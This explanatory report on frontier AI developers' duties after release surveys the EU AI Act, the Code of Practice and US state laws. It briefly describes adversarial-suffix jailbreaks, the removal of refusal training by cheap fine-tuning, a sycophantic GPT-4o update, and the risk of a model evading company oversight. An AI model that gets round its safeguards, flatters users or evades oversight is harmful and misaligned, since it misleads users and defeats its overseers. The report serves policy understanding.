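# What frontier AI developers owe after release: duties during deployment, sale and retirement

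## Why a developer's responsibility continues after release

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Laws, codes of practice and the companies' own policies increasingly give them duties that continue after a model's release: to watch for misuse, test the model again when it changes, keep it secure, report serious incidents, and restrict or withdraw it if the risk grows too high. These duties follow the model lifecycle, which runs from the start of the main training run, through release and later changes, to retirement.

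The most detailed text on the subject is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"). The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Three US states, South Korea and China have passed rules that partly overlap with the Code.

### How a model reaches its users

Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model, so a decision about release is largely about who gets to hold them. The developer can keep the weights and offer the model in its own app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. It can let a cloud platform such as Amazon's or Microsoft's offer the model to the platform's customers. Or it can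 publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

Developers often mix these routes. When Meta released its Muse Wonder model in October 2026, it gave outside programmers access through its API and coding tool, and planned to run the paid tier of its own AI agent on the model (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Meta had published the weights of a much smaller model but had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's.

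How a model is released determines what its developer can still do later. Requests to an app or an API normally pass through computers that the developer controls, so it can log or filter them, replace the model, or switch it off. On a cloud platform, the host may hold some of that control and some of the records. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer does not see what they do with them and cannot recall the copies.

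Under EU law, a provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or services. Suppose a software firm buys API access to a developer's model, builds a tool for screening loan applications and sells it to a bank. The developer is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the tool, and the bank is the deployer. If the software firm fine-tunes the model by training it further on its own data, it also becomes a downstream modifier.

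Release happens when a developer places a model on the market, which means first making it available for distribution or use in the EU as a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The developer releases a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model. A product name doesn't reliably identify a snapshot, because a developer can swap the one behind "ChatGPT" without telling users.

### What testing before release cannot settle

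A test before release examines one version of a model, with one set of safeguards (measures that reduce the risk from a model in use, such as refusal training, filters and limits on access), against the uses and attacks that the testers thought of. The model, its safeguards, and the ways people use and attack it can all change within weeks.

Developers change their models after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The update had done well in OpenAI's own tests, but the company withdrew it within days. A developer can also change what a model can do without changing its weights, by giving it web access, a longer memory or more computing time for each answer.

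Users find new uses for a model after its release. About two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, an outside programmer published Auto-GPT, a program that fed the model's output back to it in a loop so that it could set itself tasks and work through them with little supervision. People could now run GPT-4 as an autonomous agent, although OpenAI was not selling it as one.

Attackers also develop new methods after a model is released. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used an automated search to find strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, made models comply with it. They ran the search on open-weight models, but the same strings also worked, to differing degrees, on the closed models behind ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The developers could not have tested for this attack before releasing those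 models because nobody had invented it yet.

Developers therefore need post-market monitoring, which means gathering information on a model's behaviour, use and effects from its release until its retirement. This is partly to catch serious incidents, in which a model contributes, directly or indirectly, to a kind of harm listed in law, such as death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Monitoring can also catch near misses, which could have become serious incidents but did not. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the Code's practical reason for keeping records before anything goes wrong, which is that the information that explains an incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time the developer hears of the harm.

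The developer remains responsible after release because only it can retrain the model or change its safeguards for every customer at once, and only it can notice that forty customers have reported the same odd behaviour. Deployers also have duties, and the bank in the example knows far more about its loan applicants than the developer does. The case for the developer's responsibility is weaker where it can see little of how the model is used, as on some cloud platforms. It is weakest for open-weight models, where the developer can still collect reports but cannot repair the copies that people already hold. Much of the work on those models has to happen before publication, because a mistake found later may be impossible to fix.

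### From a white paper to a legal duty

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a group that included people from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made an early and influential statement of the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that governments would have to intervene during a model's development, at deployment and after deployment, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse of a deployed model is hard to prevent, and models spread quickly.

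For the last stage, they proposed that if someone discovers significant new information about a model's capabilities after deployment, the developer should repeat its risk assessment and update its safeguards. This would cover both plain discoveries and "post-deployment enhancement techniques", a simple example being a program like Auto-GPT. They doubted that self-regulation would be enough, but conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too loose to put into a regulation.

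For the next two years governments mostly got promises. On 30 October 2023 the G7 countries published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which no regulator enforces. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The first is to manage risk before and throughout deployment. The second covers only the period after deployment, and asks developers to find and fix vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse.

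AI companies write safety frameworks to explain how they assess severe risks, what risk they will tolerate and which safeguards they will apply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first framework to September of that year. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework, assess risks across a model's lifecycle, and keep checking whether their safeguards were adequate.

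By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework. According to METR's count, all twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models and a way of updating the policy. Only nine specify when or how often the company will run evaluations, and nine give conditions for halting a planned deployment. These figures describe what the companies wrote and don't show whether they did it.

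The Code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, turned the idea into a procedure. Under its opening principle, "appropriate lifecycle management", signatories recognise that they should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks" before and after a model goes on the market. Measure 1.2, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, sets two levels of effort.

The lower level of assessment is continuous. Signatories run light evaluations, such as automated ones, at trigger points that they choose in advance and justify. A trigger might be a date, a wider group of users, more computing power per answer or a new tool for the model to use. Signatories also monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. If any of this raises concerns, they must widen or deepen the assessment, and they adjust their safeguards to match.

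The upper level is a full assessment in four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that stem from the model.
2. Analyse each of them.
3. Decide whether they are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and begin again.

Signatories carry out this assessment before placing a model on the market, and again whenever certain later changes occur. They record the outcome in a Model Report, where they explain to the AI Office why they consider the model's risks acceptable. The AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Signatories do not have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that still holds. This is essentially the 2023 proposal, but it specifies what triggers an assessment, how the outcome is documented and who receives the report.

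### Which instruments bind, and since when

Article 55 of the AI Act creates the legal duties behind the Code. It applies to models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable general-purpose models. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure digitally and physically. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office could not enforce them until a year later, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

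The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

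The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance with the Act. CSET described the Code as bringing a "presumption of conformity", but the Act reserves that presumption for formal European standards. A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act and must show in other ways that it meets them.

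Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission now lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which announced in 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and neither are the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many developers the safety chapter covers, because its chairs assumed while drafting that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it.

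In the United States, these duties come from state law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The large developers it covers can already register, and the state attorney general has announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

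Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that adds a yearly independent third-party audit, which neither of the other two states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit and framework duties begin only in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) are nearly identical. Their main requirement is that a large developer publish a safety framework and then comply with it, so a promise that was voluntary in Seoul becomes enforceable.

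| Instrument | Does it bind? | Since when | Duties after release | Where to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate the model, mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Article 55; CSET |
| The Code | No, but it is a recognised way to comply with the Act | 10 July 2025 | Continuous light evaluation and monitoring, updated safeguards, new full assessments after certain changes | Measure 1.2; Future of Life Institute |
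| California SB 53 | Yes | January 2026 | Keep to the published framework and review it yearly, publish a new report for a substantially modified model, respond to critical safety incidents | Section 22757.12; Counsel Stack |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, once in force | 1 January 2027 | As in California, with a faster incident deadline and a disclosure statement every two years | Section 1421; New York State Senate; Wiley |
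| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, once in force | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Transparency, safety and reporting duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Levi and colleagues; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, with a grace period for fines of at least a year | 22 January 2026 | For the most heavily trained systems: manage risk across the lifecycle, monitor and respond to safety incidents | Article 32 |
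| China's Interim Measures on generative AI services | Yes, for services to the public in mainland China | 15 August 2023 | Stop and remove illegal content, correct the model, act against users who break the law, report to regulators, handle complaints | Articles 14 and 15 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | No | September 2024; second version September 2025 | Guidance on monitoring risks and responding to incidents | The framework's advice to developers and service providers |
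| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | No | 30 October 2023 | Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse | Actions 1 and 2 |
| Seoul commitments and company frameworks | No, except where a state law makes a framework binding | Frameworks since September 2023; Seoul since May 2024 | Assess risk across the lifecycle, check that safeguards stay adequate | METR |

South Korea's law is the closest to the European approach because it also addresses risk across the lifecycle. The Chinese measures instead cover what a public service generates and what its users do with it, whether or not the model is near the frontier.

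The Code sets stricter requirements than the American laws do, except on openness. The transparency sections of the California and New York laws contain no general duty to monitor a model in use. They require the developer to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and they let it define in its own framework when a modified model differs enough to need a new report. But the state laws require developers to publish their frameworks on a public website, subject to redactions, whereas signatories of the Code send theirs to the AI Office and publish summaries only under limited conditions, a restriction that CSET criticised.

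The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a draft statement that federal rules already displace some state AI laws. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

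Congress could override state AI laws, which the executive branch has not done. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

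However, Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan called for the federal rules to set a minimum, so that states could keep stricter ones. The House will have a Democratic majority when it takes up the question in January. Until Congress passes a bill or a court strikes a law down, developers have to plan for the state duties to take effect on the dates in the table.

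## Working out which companies, models and periods are covered

Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, to decide which companies a law covers. They chose this measure because a company can estimate it before it has a model to test.

### Which companies the thresholds catch

The AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Article 2, reproduced as amended this year in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that wants to stay outside the Act must exclude the EU market clearly and unequivocally. If a customer outside Europe then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the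 customer becomes the model's provider.

The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind companies or courts. The guidelines use two compute thresholds. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider then has fairly light duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the duties of Article 55 apply. Neither threshold depends on the company's revenue. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the lighter duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

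A provider can contest the presumption by showing, for instance with benchmark results, that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but it must comply while the European Commission considers the argument. It can't argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of what the Act requires of a model with systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

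The count covers more than the main training run. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with a model and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing used for all 100. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used to train a smaller one (distillation). The estimate may be off by up to 30%. A developer should make the estimate before the main run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10^25 floating-point operations, so this first duty can fall due before the model is fully trained.

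California's compute threshold is ten times higher. Under SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also have a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments.

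New York's RAISE Act copies these definitions, as the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shows. It applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

South Korea's coverage is less clear because accounts of its enforcement decree conflict. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives a threshold of 10^26 operations, taken from the ministry's notice of a draft decree. According to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the system's operation must also be capable of posing systemic risk. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* describes the signed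 version as lacking the drafted safety provisions. A company near 10^26 operations should therefore check the decree itself before relying on that number.

The table applies the thresholds to four imaginary companies that sell in all these places.

| Training compute and last year's revenue | EU | California, and New York from 2027 | South Korea, if the drafted threshold holds |
|---|---|---|---|
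| 5×10^24 operations, $2 billion | General-purpose duties only, unless the Commission designates the model | Outside the law | Below the threshold |
| 4×10^25 operations, $200 million | Systemic-risk duties | Outside the law | Below the threshold |
| 2×10^26 operations, $200 million | Systemic-risk duties | Basic report and incident reports | Covered if the system may pose systemic risk |
| 2×10^26 operations, $2 billion | Systemic-risk duties | The same, plus a safety framework, risk summaries and internal-use summaries | Covered if the system may pose systemic risk |

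The second company is the most likely to overlook its duties, because a lawyer who had read only the American statutes would tell it that it had none.

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also pose catastrophic risk one day. The law therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions, so a company that the law doesn't cover today will have to check again.

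### When the duties begin and end

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the main training run, excluding any smaller experimental runs before it. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release.

According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a company's changes to its own model could have created a new model under the working paper that the Commission put out for consultation, but they never do under the final guidelines. A developer that fine-tunes its model every month therefore doesn't acquire twelve new models a year, each with its own paperwork. But it also can't disregard what it knew about the earlier version when it updates the model.

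The broad definition makes it unclear whether a distilled model counts separately from the larger model it came from. The Commission cites distillation as one reason it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, which suggests that the small model may share the large one's lifecycle. But the compute rules let the developer leave out the large model's training, which suggests that the small model could count separately and fall below 10^25. A developer that plans to treat the small model as separate would be wise to ask the AI Office first.

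Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who chaired the drafting, explain in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that one model may have many versions within this single lifecycle, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A risk assessment has to cover all the versions that together create the model's risk, including the most advanced ones, copies of them with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. If a company's staff work with a version that has no safeguards, the company has to assess that version as well as the well-guarded one in its public app.

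It is less clear when a model's lifecycle ends than when it begins. The European Commission defines the lifecycle as covering a model's use as well as its availability, so it may continue after post-market monitoring has stopped. For example, a developer that withdraws a model from sale but keeps it running for its own staff is still using it. Copies of an open-weight model can stay in use for years, and the Commission's definition doesn't specify when the developer's duties for such a model end.

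The California and New York laws attach duties to events, such as the deployment of a new model, and neither law defines a model's retirement. A developer can also come under the laws by training an existing model further. For example, if it releases a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and then uses another 2×10^25 on reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding good answers, the total reaches 1.1×10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. A developer's status can also change with its revenue, which is measured over the previous calendar year, so a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027.

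### Models that a company keeps for its own use

A developer may run a model inside the company for months before releasing it, or never release it. Even without a release, staff could misuse the model, a thief could copy it, or the model could act against instructions while it has access to the company's systems.

EU law covers some internal use of models through its definition of placing on the market. The European Commission includes internal use if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that uses an unreleased model to filter requests to its paid chatbot would seem to meet the first condition. Internal use that meets neither condition is normally exempt, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. However, recital 97 of the Act states that models with systemic risk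 should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

The recital leaves unclear which obligations are relevant to a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and there is disagreement over how far that exception covers models being tested.

The Code also reaches models that fall outside the definition of placing on the market. Samwald and colleagues define "use" of a model as use by the signatory or anyone else. A signatory's safety framework must take account of the models it is developing and using as well as those it sells, and its lighter assessments continue throughout a model's lifecycle. But a signatory that never sells a model may never have to carry out the full assessment that the Code requires before release.

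SB 53 has separate rules for internal use. In the text that AGORA reproduces, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, and lending it to an outside company mainly for evaluation doesn't count. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. But a large developer's framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company. The framework must also describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

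New York's rule is almost the same, but its new office within the Department of Financial Services must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one. In both states, the summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

California's approach is the more explicit of the two, because someone checking a large developer can ask for a specific document due on a known date. But the developer only has to summarize "any assessment" it has made, and the law sets no minimum for how often or how thoroughly it must assess a model in internal use. The Code requires more substance but is less clear about when a model that stays inside the company must have its full assessment.

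### When altering a model makes a company its provider

Companies often adapt models they did not build. If all of them counted as providers, a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its discharge letters could owe the Commission the same documentation as the company that trained the model. But exempting them all would let a company transform a model and leave all the responsibility with its original developer.

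The European Commission treats anyone who modifies a model as the provider of the altered version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its main indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission made the threshold relative because training a large model on a given quantity of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data.

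If a developer trained a model with 3×10^25 operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model with 2×10^23 operations has used 2% of the threshold, so it remains a customer and has no provider's duties for the model.

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the modifier cannot reasonably know or estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 for models with systemic risk (threshold 10^25) and about 3.3×10^22 for other general-purpose models (threshold 10^23).

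| What the modifier knows of the original model | Threshold | Fine-tuning with 2×10^23 operations | Modification with 5×10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took 3×10^25 operations | 10^25 | Below | Below |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | About 3.3×10^24 | Below | Above |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | About 3.3×10^22 | Above | Above |

A modifier should ask the developer how much compute was used to train the original model. In the last column, a company that doesn't know this figure becomes a provider, when it would have remained a customer for the same work on the same model had it known.

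A modifier that crosses the threshold on an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, a modified version that crosses the threshold counts as having systemic risk too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the same Article 55 duties as the original developer.

The guidelines leave some common cases open. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't settle whether the compute from successive modifications should be counted together. Four rounds of 3×10^24 operations on the model in the example would each fall well below 10^25, but they total 1.2×10^25. The guidelines emphasize a model's whole lifecycle and cumulative compute, which suggests adding the rounds together, so a cautious company would keep a running total.

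It can also be unclear who modified a model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, where the customer supplies the data and the developer's computers change the weights. The European Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding such cases. If the developer keeps control, the altered model may be another version of its own model, in which case the developer has to include the customer's fine-tuning in its assessment.

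The main criticism of the one-third rule is that compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions that fine-tuned open-weight models on fairly small datasets and quickly saw a material change in capabilities, using far less than a third of the original model's compute. This observation comes from a law firm and includes no figures.

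The evidence on safeguards is firmer. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model began to comply with harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. That change makes the model more dangerous even if the fine-tuning taught it nothing new.

The European Commission's wording allows for such cases, because the test is whether a change is significant and compute is only an indicator of that. But the Commission's question-and-answer page states that companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Most companies will read that as a fixed threshold. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that few modifications cross it today, and says it may change its approach as companies spend more on modification.

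For now, the original developer bears most of the consequences of cheap modifications. The European Commission justifies shifting duties to the modifier above the threshold by saying that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen so large a change. This implies that the original provider should foresee many of the smaller ones. A developer about to publish weights should therefore assess the model on the assumption that somebody will remove its refusal training for a few dollars.

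California and New York have no one-third rule. On the most natural reading of their definitions, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations. A company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model would fall outside both laws, and nobody would have to publish a report on the altered version.

A company can also become a provider in the EU without training anything, by changing what an AI system is for. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. Suppose a bank buys a general office assistant and uses it to score loan applications. Under Article 25, the bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed the model's weights. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the original provider may then have to support the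 new provider.

A developer that sells its own app could become the provider of a high-risk system by advertising the app as an assistant "for any task". Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under draft guidance from May 2026, the Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses.

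### Older models and postponed duties

Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this deadline to a model's whole lifecycle, including the provider's own updates. A developer that released a model in June 2025 and has updated it since can therefore apparently still use the later deadline, even if the current version is far more capable than the first. Providers do not have to retrain an old model to undo past actions if that is impossible or if the information about its training data no longer exists, but they must disclose and justify each such gap.

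The state laws treat older models differently. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, so a model released in New York in December 2026 needs no report there until its developer substantially modifies it. A large developer's framework must cover all its frontier models, including older ones.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Mayer Brown reports that the Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation that took effect in July 2026, moved the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. A system already in service before the date that applies to it is covered only if its design later changes significantly.

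The postponement didn't change model developers' duties. In the loan example from the first section, the developer has had to assess and reduce systemic risk since August 2025, but the Act's detailed rules on high-risk systems don't apply to the software firm and the bank until December 2027.

### Whether the developer or the deployer should carry the duties

People disagreed about this division long before the postponement made it so uneven. Those who favour duties on developers base their case on control. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that misuse is hard to stop once a model has spread. In April 2023, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others reached a similar conclusion while focusing on other harms, such as bias and the misuse of personal data. They argued that the original developer chooses the data and the design,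 and that a law covering only applications would let it profit from uses far downstream while using a standard disclaimer to pass responsibility to its customers.

The argument for focusing on deployers begins with the context in which a model is used. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made it in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), using the example of a phishing email. The text of a good phishing email looks like ordinary business correspondence, and the harm comes from the link or attachment that the criminal adds later. A model given only the request for text can't distinguish the two, and a model that refused every such request would be useless to honest office workers. An email provider can see the link and the sender, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences there.

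Governments have made the same argument. During the final negotiations over the AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wrote in a joint paper that the risks came from how AI systems were used, not from the technology itself. They wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill on frontier models, partly because it took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. Newsom also warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

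The first camp's best reply is that deployers sometimes intend harm, and someone trying to make a pathogen will not carry out an impact assessment. A rule for deployers helps against careless banks and hospitals, but it does little about a malicious user with an API key, whom only the developer may be able to stop. The phishing example also doesn't refute Kak and colleagues' point about design. If a model has learned a bias from its training data, every deployer can test for it, but few could remove it.

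Narayanan and Kapoor still think developers should test models, mainly to give early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. They want outsiders to lead that testing because a developer has an interest in finding little. They also ask how much a model adds to what a criminal could already do without it. California and New York have adopted a version of this idea. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes a model's output if substantially similar information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model.

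Much of the disagreement over who should be responsible disappears once the harm is specified. Help with a biological weapon is dangerous in almost any setting, so the case for holding the developer responsible is strong. Whether a loan tool discriminates depends on the bank's data, its cut-off score and what its staff do with the result, none of which the developer sees. The laws roughly follow this division. EU law makes the model's provider responsible for systemic risks, and the system's provider and deployer responsible for most risks of particular uses. The California and New York laws cover only catastrophic risk.

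Responsibility for cyberattacks and manipulation is harder to assign, because they can do large-scale damage even when each request looks innocent. The developer and the companies that build on its model need each other's information to address these risks. The AI Act requires the developer to document for those companies what the model can and can't do, and they can complain to the AI Office if the developer breaks the rules. Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what software others will build the model into, and to cooperate with licensees and modifiers, under information-sharing agreements if necessary.

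The New York State Senate's text also preserves a large developer's right to assert that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm. This right matters most when a victim seeks compensation. To answer that defence, a deployer would need records of what the developer told it about the model and what it told the developer about its own use.

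## Setting the terms on which a model is released and sold

A developer sets many of its later duties when it releases a model. The level of risk it accepts becomes the standard for later reassessments, and its contracts determine whether it may keep logs, cut off a customer or ask what a customer's software does. These terms are much harder to change once thousands of companies depend on the model.

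Under the Code, most of the paperwork is due around the time of release. A signatory must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office the Model Report by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the signatory must first submit an interim report that justifies accepting the risk.

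### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Measure 4.1 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires signatories to define risk tiers, or measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached, so that the developer always knows what to watch for. Signatories must use tiers for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and large-scale manipulation. For other risks, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

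METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to check the identity of any customer who wanted to use its advanced cyber capabilities. METR warns that the safeguards in its template may not be enough for their tiers.

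Signatories must also leave a safety margin for capabilities that improve after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and safeguards that attackers get around. The Code gives no formula for this margin. Suppose tests put a model at six hours on METR's scale, but the developer's earlier models turned out to be about 50% better than their first tests indicated. The same error would put this model at nine hours, so the developer should apply the eight-hour tier's safeguards now.

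Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop, use or sell a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must add safeguards and reassess. It must also hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary.

The main weakness of this procedure is that developers write their own criteria. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) closely follows the Code's wording and promises "appropriate safety margins", but its section on accepting risk contains no thresholds or margins that an outsider could check. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would release a highly capable model only once it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, which also leaves much to its judgement. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026 after concluding that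 a forthcoming model might have reached its critical threshold for cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The AI Office can question a signatory's reasoning, but it doesn't license models, so the signatory can release one without waiting for the Office's response.

### Writing down what would overturn the decision

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification for release would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the signatory has to update the report. Writing the conditions before release is important because a company already earning money from a model has an incentive to explain away a bad result.

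Here is a useless condition:

> We will reconsider our decision if we have reason to believe that the model's risks are no longer acceptable.

This condition is circular, because it is met only once the developer has already changed its mind. xAI's framework has a similar trigger for new tests, though xAI doesn't present it as a Measure 7.2 condition. The trigger applies when the company believes its grounds for accepting a model's risks have changed significantly. On its own, this would give a reviewer nothing to check, but xAI also lists more concrete triggers, such as a serious incident.

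A well-drafted condition for an imaginary model might read:

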